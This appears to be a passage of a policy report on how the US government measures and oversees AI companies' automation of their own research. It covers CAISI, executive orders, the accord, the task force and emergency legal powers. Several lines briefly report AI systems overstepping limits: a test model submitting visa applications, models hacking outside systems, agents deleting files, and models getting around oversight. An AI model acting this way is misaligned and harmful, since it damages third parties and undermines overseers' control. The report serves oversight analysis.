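| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Approval can become a formality |

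For confidential reports to governments, Chan and colleagues favour four of these: AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power, and the capital share. The capital share is one of the easier figures to produce, because a company's accountants already have most of the data, but it is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, a capital share of 80 percent. If chip prices rise by a quarter and nothing else changes, the share rises to 83 percent, even though AI is doing no more of the research. A rise would more likely reflect automation if the company had also moved many of its chips from training models to running AI researchers.

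A company also has a reason to manipulate any number that officials act on. If a rule applied once AI led half of all research tasks, a company could have an employee sign off on each task and call it human-led. Spending and chip use measure automation only indirectly, but they are worth including because they are harder to fake, since suppliers and financial auditors see some of the same transactions.

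Chan and colleagues suggest reading the indicators together, for example, AI's role in high-stakes decisions alongside the defect rate. At a hypothetical company in January, AI systems play a substantial part in 10 percent of high-stakes decisions, and 2 percent of AI-generated work has a serious defect. By June the figures are 40 percent and 4 percent. If the defect rate is the same for work used in those decisions, the share of high-stakes decisions involving faulty AI work has risen from 0.2 percent to 1.6 percent, or from one in 500 to eight in 500.

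If the defect rate had instead fallen to 0.5 percent, the result in June would still be one decision in 500. AI's role would have quadrupled without making faulty decisions more common. An official who saw only the first indicator could not tell these two cases apart.

But the defect rate would also fall if staff stopped checking, so the indicator separates work by how closely people reviewed it, and an official would want to know how much time researchers spend on review. Even then, some errors will go unnoticed, particularly if AI produces results that people find hard to understand.

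Companies have begun to publish some of these measurements. Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development and its ability to oversee AI agents, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). OpenAI has reported how quickly its researchers run experiments, how they use coding agents, and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what level of any metric would make it limit automation.

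### What CAISI can see

CAISI is the obvious agency to collect such figures. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and its earlier partners give it access to some models before release, which is more than any other civilian agency has. But the agreements are voluntary, and testing what a finished model can do doesn't reveal how much of its developer's research it is doing.

The government has tested a model's ability to do AI research at least once. In late 2024 CAISI, under its old name, and its British counterpart included AI development tasks in a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's more recent public work has covered other subjects. Scale AI's first benchmark made in partnership with CAISI, published in October 2026, concerns the risks of AI in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A wider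 evaluation programme that NIST launched in July starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

CAISI may be privately testing how well AI models can do research. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, so the lack of published tests is weak evidence that it isn't running them. But its official list of risks does not include automated research, and an agency this small has to choose which risks to work on.

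In a letter to the appropriations committees, House members (2026) put NIST's last budget at $1.85 billion, of which CAISI received $10 million, or about half of one percent. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, because it includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the latter of which ended in September.

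The institute estimated what CAISI would need by pricing the staff, computing power and programmes for each of its duties. A minimal version, able to run basic evaluations and write simple standards, would cost $26 million a year. The institute's main proposal of at least $84 million would fund 184 people, or about $457,000 per person. That is far more than a government salary, mostly because testing frontier models is expensive.

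Fist and colleagues call the $84 million a minimum for managing a response to automated research. They think CAISI's autonomy matters even more than its size, and they want it to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes. This gives CAISI that access but arguably reduces its autonomy.

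Hardly anyone in the debate defends CAISI's present budget. Michael Kratsios of OSTP told lawmakers in January that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Rep. Jay Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's page *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call reported that Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would also authorise funding. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

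### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the administration's main attempt to see advanced models early. Most of it is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to set up two things.

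One is a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework that lets a company ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The company can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together.

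A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter period suits the order's purpose. Early access lets defenders find and patch software flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, but each extra day also delays the defenders' own partners.

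For measuring automated research, when the period starts matters more than how long it lasts. The 30-day period comes just before a company shares a model outside the company. A company could use a model for research for six months before the period starts, and if it never shared the model, the period would never start. The provision for models "under development" partly addresses this, because a company could bring in an internal model at any time, though it has no duty to do so.

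Using hacking ability as the only threshold is the more serious limitation. A model that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. In practice, both abilities depend heavily on coding, so the government will probably see many of the models that matter, but it will have tested them for hacking rather than AI research. The order also puts the NSA in charge of the decision, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

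Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A duty to report figures is none of these, so the order does not rule one out, but it does not create one either.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, is the bill that deals most directly with measurement. In the press release *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating research. The bill is less than three pages long and would amend one section of the law that governs NIST.

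Its first clause would give NIST's director a new duty to assess trends in AI capabilities that might contribute to scientific breakthroughs, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. The director would use companies' disclosures under the bill, "if any", and other information. This duty is useful because it would survive a change in the administration's priorities. But the clause sets no deadline, provides no money and does not require the director to report the results to Congress or anyone else.

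The second clause concerns the agreements under which the government tests models before release. The director could sign such an agreement with a frontier developer only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to create the model under test. The bill gives three examples of what the director could ask for:

- a metric that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
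- an estimate of how much of AI's work on the model had no human review;
- an explanation of how the company arrived at that estimate.

The estimate of unreviewed work is the best of these because it bears on oversight as well as automation, and a company could not avoid it by saying that it keeps no suitable records. The existing metrics would be easy for companies to hand over but hard to compare, since each company defines its own. Because disclosure would happen only "on request", a director who never asked would never find out. The disclosure would also cover only how the company built the model under test, not what its newest internal model was doing that week.

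A third clause would require every such test to evaluate whether the model can do AI research autonomously. This would fill the gap in CAISI's official list of risks.

Harrigan stressed in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the bill contains no new mandates and that working with NIST would remain voluntary. This makes the bill easier to pass, but if a company refused to share its automation figures, the director could not sign any testing agreement with it, and the government would lose the chance to test that company's model for hacking or weapons risks before release. Most companies would probably accept the terms, given how much several of them already publish, but those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

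The bill, H.R. 10180, was introduced on August 27 and went to the House Science Committee, according to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180*. In September, PRIA's page *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed Harrigan as the bill's only cosponsor. Like all bills in this Congress, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it by then, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

### The mandatory alternative

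Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on September 29, 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part. The department could demand a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Evaluators would look for scheming and for situations where people might lose control of a system. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no further action, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*.

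Kwon and Casper found a weakness in the bill's definitions. The bill bars developers that do not comply from deploying their systems, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company that kept its best model for its own research would arguably still have to take part in the programme, but if it refused, the ban would not stop it from using the model.

They also point out that the department can demand material only from companies it knows are covered, and that it may not know about purely internal systems. The first concern seems overstated for the United States, where only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models and all of them are well known in the field. The second is right, because an official who does not know that an internal model exists cannot ask for its weights, and the bill requires no routine report that would reveal it.

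Two newer bills would require such reports. The *FRONTIER Act*, listed on LegiScan, was introduced by three Republicans and three Democrats in July 2026. It would require large developers to send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They would also have to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 addresses automation more directly. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The government would then learn that a company had reached that threshold, but not how quickly it was approaching the next one.

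### What California and New York require

For now, the strongest reporting duties in the United States come from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025. Each requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around its oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, they must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

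The laws differ in some details. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California protects whistleblowers who work on such risks. New York makes developers register with a state office and renew every two years.

These laws would give a federal official less information about automation than one might expect. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can argue about when the duty begins. The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may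 be very different, but if no single change seemed important, state officials would not learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary.

Neither law requires companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Fist and colleagues add that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. California may still improve matters by how it implements its law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

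California may also share the reports it receives under its law with the federal government, which could give federal officials information on internal models that no federal statute provides.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could cut off that source. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the June order builds on it, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. Congress can override a state statute, which an executive order cannot do by itself. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could also override three state laws on frontier developers.

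Whether this would leave the government better or worse informed depends on what replaces the state laws. A single federal reporting duty would spare companies from meeting different deadlines in different states and send their reports to officials who can compare them with classified intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a separate bill, contains such a duty. But if Congress overrode the state laws first and left federal reporting for later, the country would lose its only mandatory reports on internal use while that use is growing quickly.

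### Voluntary or required

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed breakdown of how a company uses its chips would show competitors, including Chinese companies, which research methods it is prioritizing. Fist and colleagues consider these concerns manageable, arguing that leading American and Chinese companies already know most industry-level technical figures. They also argue that the public's interest in knowing about automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for details of new breakthroughs. They want companies to publish a long list of metrics but oppose a legal mandate to do so. They would require disclosure only for matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

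In their later paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports on automation. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, which avoids much of the trade-secret problem. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts confidential business information from disclosure.

Confidential reports could still leak, or foreign spies could steal them. The danger depends largely on what the government collects. Learning that a company spends 30 percent of its computing power on AI systems that do research would help a thief, but far less than stealing the company's model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the government demand the model, and the Department of Energy would then have to protect it at least as well as the company does. A few totals would be safer to collect than the model and more useful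 for measuring automation.

The best argument against mandatory reporting is that companies do not agree on what counts as a research task or as human review. A statute should therefore require the reports but let CAISI choose the indicators.

Voluntary reporting adapts easily, but companies can leave out whatever makes them look bad, and they can stop reporting at any time. OpenAI and Google report no figure comparable to Anthropic's 26 percent, so nobody can say which company has automated its AI research the furthest.

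Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the figures as industry-wide totals. Totals would work well for the public, but officials need each company's numbers. If one company's automation rose from 30 to 70 percent while four others of the same size stayed at 30, the average would rise only to 38, and officials would miss the change they were looking for.

Someone also has to check the figures. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord could help check the figures if their contracts cover automated research.

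On balance, requiring companies to file a short, confidential report seems worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect much of the data, and the report would not slow anyone's research. Strict rules on who sees the figures would reduce the risk of favouritism but not remove it.

### Grade: begun

Measurement counts as "begun" because some companies report voluntarily; the federal government has contributed little. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped publishing, the grade would depend on whether CAISI tests unreleased models for research ability, and CAISI has not recently published any such test.

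The administration could improve on this without waiting for Congress. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary contracts, and the government has already renegotiated some of them this year. The next time it renegotiates, it could ask companies to add the main terms of the Whitesides-Harrigan bill, which are disclosure of unreviewed AI work and a test of research ability.

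## Who is in charge: the White House accord, the task force and Congress

Suppose a frontier company finds on a Monday that its newest internal model has tripled the pace of its research, and its executives plan to decide by Friday whether to give the model more chips. The government would have days to learn of this, judge how serious it was and choose a response. No federal law requires the company to tell anyone. If it wanted to, it could call CAISI, the White House science office, the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency or the Director of National Intelligence, but each might assume another was dealing with it.

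The president can settle any argument among these officials, since they all work for him, but someone would need to check the facts and prepare options for him first. President Obama assigned responsibilities for major cyberattacks in a 2016 directive. The Justice Department leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security leads assistance to the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. No public directive does the same for a sudden acceleration of AI research. The administration's main steps so far are a voluntary accord with six companies and a task force with a 120-day deadline.

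### The accord's four commitments

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is one page long, with a second page for signatures. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company is to have four layers of controls:

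1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
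4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of the four covers how fast a company's AI is improving or how much of its research is done by AI systems. The attendees were familiar with the subject. The Free Press Journal reports that the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that companies slow frontier development or risk losing control.

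The first commitment comes closest to covering automated AI research. The phrase "areas like" allows for other risks, so a company could choose to monitor its models' ability to do AI research. Companies also have to monitor models "during training and deployment", which should cover unreleased models and is an improvement on rules that apply only when a product goes on sale. But a company could ignore automated research altogether without breaking the commitment.

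The auditors and the internal team report to the company's board committee, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to report to the government. In the Monday example, the company could follow the accord fully without any government official learning that its research had tripled in speed.

The four layers closely resemble how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. That system works tolerably well, but it has legal backing. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for chief executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Accountants also have detailed common standards for correct accounts. AI auditors do not yet have equivalent standards, although Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

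The companies also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations". This acknowledgement sets no date or condition, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it vague. It does keep the signatories from arguing later that they had agreed to permanent self-regulation, but it covers only the accord's own measures. If Congress copied all four into a statute, companies would have to hire auditors, but there would still be no limit on the pace of automated research and no official responsible for monitoring it.

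### What the new name means

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order also forbids the executive branch to "acknowledge the usage" of the old term in official settings, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

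The order defines "super intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers exactly what the old one did. One such definition, in a 2020 statute, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which covers even an email spam filter. Researchers use the word for a system far beyond human ability, and the order does not take the large step of adopting that meaning.

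Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. They could change if Congress enacts a new definition, which the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The draft was due on November 28.

If federal law defined superintelligence broadly enough to include spam filters, Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on it would need another term or a careful exception. Officials writing warning signs of superintelligence into an emergency plan would have the same problem, because any office computer would meet the definition.

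Some agencies still say "AI", even though Trump has called people who do not use the new term "the enemy", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On December 4 Trump said that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", but that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He showed some awareness of danger but did not say what might cause it. Giella also quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang was talking about superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and he named the process that might lead to it.

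### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's AI task force is a more serious step than the name suggests. Trump announced it on October 4 with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. There are three vice chairs:

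- Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon;
- Scott Kupor, whom Trump put in charge of the federal personnel office in 2025;
- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission the same year.

This is a senior group. Clayton can reach the president quickly and sees what the intelligence agencies know about Chinese laboratories. He also ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a government supervises companies through auditors and disclosure. But his present office has no power over American AI companies, and the technical staff who test models work at CAISI and the National Security Agency.

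The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on February 12, 2027. A short deadline is sensible for a review, but an emergency could come at any time, so the task force or a permanent office that replaces it has to stay responsible after February.

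At the meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts. It is to cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability".

The third area could easily include automated research, since people may lose control of AI systems if they no longer understand how those systems were built. The council could also read it more narrowly, as a question about models that break out of their test environments. When Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025, he made his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, its co-chairs. If they still lead it, the report will come from a council whose leaders have shown little public concern about self-improvement.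 That is a reason to read the report carefully, but better evidence than they had in 2025 might persuade them.

The members also divided up the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Kupor will cover infrastructure and jobs. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems.

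Michael's system is the most useful of these for a fast-moving period because it would give companies one place to report. The task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, showed the need for it. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they have not announced how many hours or days count as a delay. California and New York have fixed deadlines for similar reports and can penalize companies that miss them.

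The system is for reporting things that go wrong, and an acceleration in research may not look like that. A company's research can double in speed without anyone hacking anything, and the models may be doing what their developers asked. Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met its own acceleration threshold is arguably the most important notice any company has given about automated research, and it did not involve a breach or a jailbreak. Michael could close this gap by adding one item to the list of what companies should report, such as AI taking over a stated share of research or progress reaching twice its earlier rate.

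According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. That isn't necessarily a failing in a first meeting, but it means the task force began its work with whatever authority its members already had in their own agencies.

### The deadlines of December 3

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the task force and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, appears in place of xAI.

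| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | How a company could comply without achieving much |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give existing staff a new title |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with a narrow scope |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Put the difficult controls years away |
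| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Set standards that it already meets |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Miss the date, having aimed for it |

The last column describes what a reluctant company might do, and some of the six will probably do much better. The order of the dates is also reasonable, since an auditor hired in December will need the standards due in January. But no auditor can properly test a company against the new standards before February, and the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. The task force's own 120-day period ends twelve days after the second deadline, so it will be able to see whether each company has an auditor and a set of standards, but probably not whether they are any good.

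A company that misses a deadline faces no automatic penalty, because the pledges remain voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and the task force could embarrass a company by announcing that it had broken its promise. The government is also a large customer and could take its business elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and publicising a safety promise that a company never intended to keep might count as deception. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which could take years.

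Informal pressure can work quickly, but it depends on how the president feels about the company. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's movement, while other signatories are on better terms with the White House. If Anthropic and a friendlier company both hired their auditors a month late, the accord would not require the administration to treat them alike. A modest fine set by law would be less flexible but much fairer.

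### For and against self-policing

The administration presents this approach as a deliberate choice. When it released the accord, Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the document to a constitution and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a commercial argument: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

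There are good reasons for this position besides convenience. The companies understand their own systems far better than any agency does, and they can act sooner. If they meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors within 93 days of signing the accord, whereas an important federal rule typically takes about two and a half years. Some voluntary scrutiny has also been valuable, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which no law required Anthropic to allow. Companies might be less open if regulators could use every admission against them.

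Huang's argument works best for harms that customers notice. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will complain and may switch to a competitor. But customers cannot see how much of a company's research is automated, and as long as nothing goes wrong, they benefit from the automation because the next model arrives sooner and works better. The need to keep customers' trust therefore gives a company little reason to slow down its internal research, and competition gives it a strong reason not to.

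Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so he was unlikely to call it sufficient. The accord also does not include the openness or the shift of computing power that Kokotajlo urged on senators the next day.

Another weakness showed on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By this account, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, which is roughly what the accord's second commitment is for, but they lacked the power to make executives listen. The accord's remedy is the board committee in its fourth commitment. The committee could help if its members are technically competent and willing to delay a profitable model,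 but directors also have a duty to shareholders, and a delay that protects the public may cost the company a great deal.

Someone can accept most of the case for self-policing and still want a named official in Washington. Airlines run their own safety departments, which benefit passengers, but the government can still close the airspace. Suppose all six companies had excellent controls and one decided that its research was moving too fast to supervise. It would probably want its competitors to slow down too, but it cannot arrange that alone, and an agreement among competitors to hold back might expose them to an antitrust case. The company would need to know which official to call, and that official would need to be able to bring the other companies into talks.

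### How Congress could take part

Because Congress cannot manage an emergency that unfolds over days, its job is to decide beforehand who may act and within what limits, and then to make sure someone outside the executive branch knows what is happening. The way its committees divide the subject makes both tasks difficult.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and its parent agency, NIST | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
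| Consumer protection and most commercial rules | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Export controls on chips | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make AI developers report | Financial Services | Banking |
| The intelligence agencies, including Clayton's office | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| The Pentagon | Armed Services | Armed Services |
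| Taxes and unemployment insurance | Ways and Means | Finance |
| Agency budgets | Appropriations | Appropriations |

Under one possible bill, companies would report their automation to CAISI, CAISI would alert the Director of National Intelligence, and the director could recommend emergency controls on chips. Three or four House committees could claim part of the bill, and any of them could hold it up. Each would also hear only part of the evidence. The science committee would learn how CAISI measures automation, and the intelligence committee would learn how close Chinese laboratories are, but the case for acting might depend on both.

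Divided jurisdiction in Congress tends to last because committee chairs rarely give up power. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. It urged Congress to consolidate this oversight, but Congress largely did not.

The Center for American Progress proposed in November that the House and Senate get around this with a joint select committee on automated AI research. Members of the existing committees could sit on it, share one expert staff and hear all the evidence together. It would also spare company leaders and Clayton from giving the same briefing eight times.

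What such a committee could achieve would depend on its powers. Most select committees can only investigate and recommend, but some joint committees have had more power. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Congress would need something close to this for automated research. However, critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. The 2011 joint committee on the federal deficit was even stronger on paper, because Congress had guaranteed a vote on whatever it proposed, but its twelve members, six from each party, could not agree on anything before their deadline.

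The two chambers can create a joint committee without the president's signature, but in the Senate a minority can usually block the resolution. A House-only committee is easier to create. In January 2023 a new Republican majority set up the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party within days of electing a speaker, with most Democrats voting in favour. The incoming Democratic majority could do the same in January 2027 if its leaders wanted to.

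Congress could also be kept informed without a new committee. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president notify only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, eight people in all. A similar arrangement for AI would let a few members from both parties learn of a sharp acceleration within hours, without sharing a company's secrets more widely in Congress. As with covert operations, the drawback is that members who cannot discuss what they have heard, even with most of their own staff, are in a poor position to object.

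The task force's 120 days end about six weeks after members of the new Congress take their seats. Democratic chairs could then ask Clayton to present the task force's conclusions in public and to say who would have handled a call like the one on that imaginary Monday. Existing committees could do this without new legislation, while the sponsors of this year's bills reintroduce them. The risk is that several committees will compete to question the same chief executives about hacking and chatbots, and none will ask about automated research.

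### Grading the task

The government has begun to settle who decides. It has a senior body with a chair and a deadline, which it lacked before October, and one of the body's members is building a channel for urgent reports. But the government has not announced any warning signs that would require someone to act on automated research, or any authority for the chair over CAISI, the National Security Agency or the Commerce Department in an emergency. On present evidence, the task force is better prepared for another Hugging Face break-in than for a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

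Moving from "begun" to "done" would take little money. The president could sign a short order that names one official and a deputy, lists two or three measurements that companies and agencies must report to them, and gives them a day to present options to the president. The order should also specify which members of Congress are told and how soon. Some people will worry about giving one official so prominent a role. That worry is reasonable if the official can also give orders to companies, but an official who only gathers facts and presents options is much less dangerous. The arrangement would still need a rehearsal, with the companies taking part, to check whether the people involved can be reached.

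## Legal powers and emergency plans if acceleration begins

If a frontier AI company reported next week that its models had suddenly sped up its research, the government could probably demand information, cut off the company's foreign users and staff, and stop buying its products. But no statute clearly lets the government order an American company to stop doing research on its own chips.

### Four powers

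| Power | What it permits | Whom it reaches | How fast it works | Where a court might object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first in the queue and demanding information | American companies | Days for one order, months for a wider scheme | Using a law meant to raise production to stop research |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions and freezing property in a declared emergency | Foreigners, and Americans who deal with them | The same day | The threat must come largely from abroad |
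| Export controls | Requiring a licence to share technology with foreigners | Any company with foreign customers or staff | Hours | Whether using a model remotely is an export |
| Procurement terms | Setting conditions on purchases, or refusing to buy | Companies that want federal business | Hours for a ban, months for new contract terms | Punishing a company under the guise of security |

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, lets an agency make a company fill a government order before all others. In theory, an agency could buy so much computing time for safety tests that the company had little left for automated research. This use is untested, and a judge might well treat it as a disguised shutdown order. The government cannot use the act to seize a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953,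 according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The power to demand information is more promising. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers share their safety test results with the Commerce Department (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). A president could reinstate those reports by order and add questions about automated research. The maximum fine is $10,000, which is small for companies of this size, although an individual can also go to prison for up to a year.

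The act also lets companies make agreements with each other under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. A company that wanted its rivals to slow down too would have few other legal ways to arrange that. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. That agreement was finished nearly five months after the president's order, but officials could draft one for AI companies now.

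That provision is permanent, but most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new contracts that give their orders priority, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that President Trump invoked the act for oil in October 2026, so his administration evidently considers at least some of the expiring powers to be in force.

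The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. That would cover Chinese spies trying to steal a model, but not an American model improving too quickly in an American data centre. Courts have also limited the act. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use it against TikTok, partly because the act exempts "informational materials", a category that might also include a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs.

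A president can declare an emergency quickly, but the rules that follow can take years. In January 2021, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the Commerce Department did not propose the rules until three years later.

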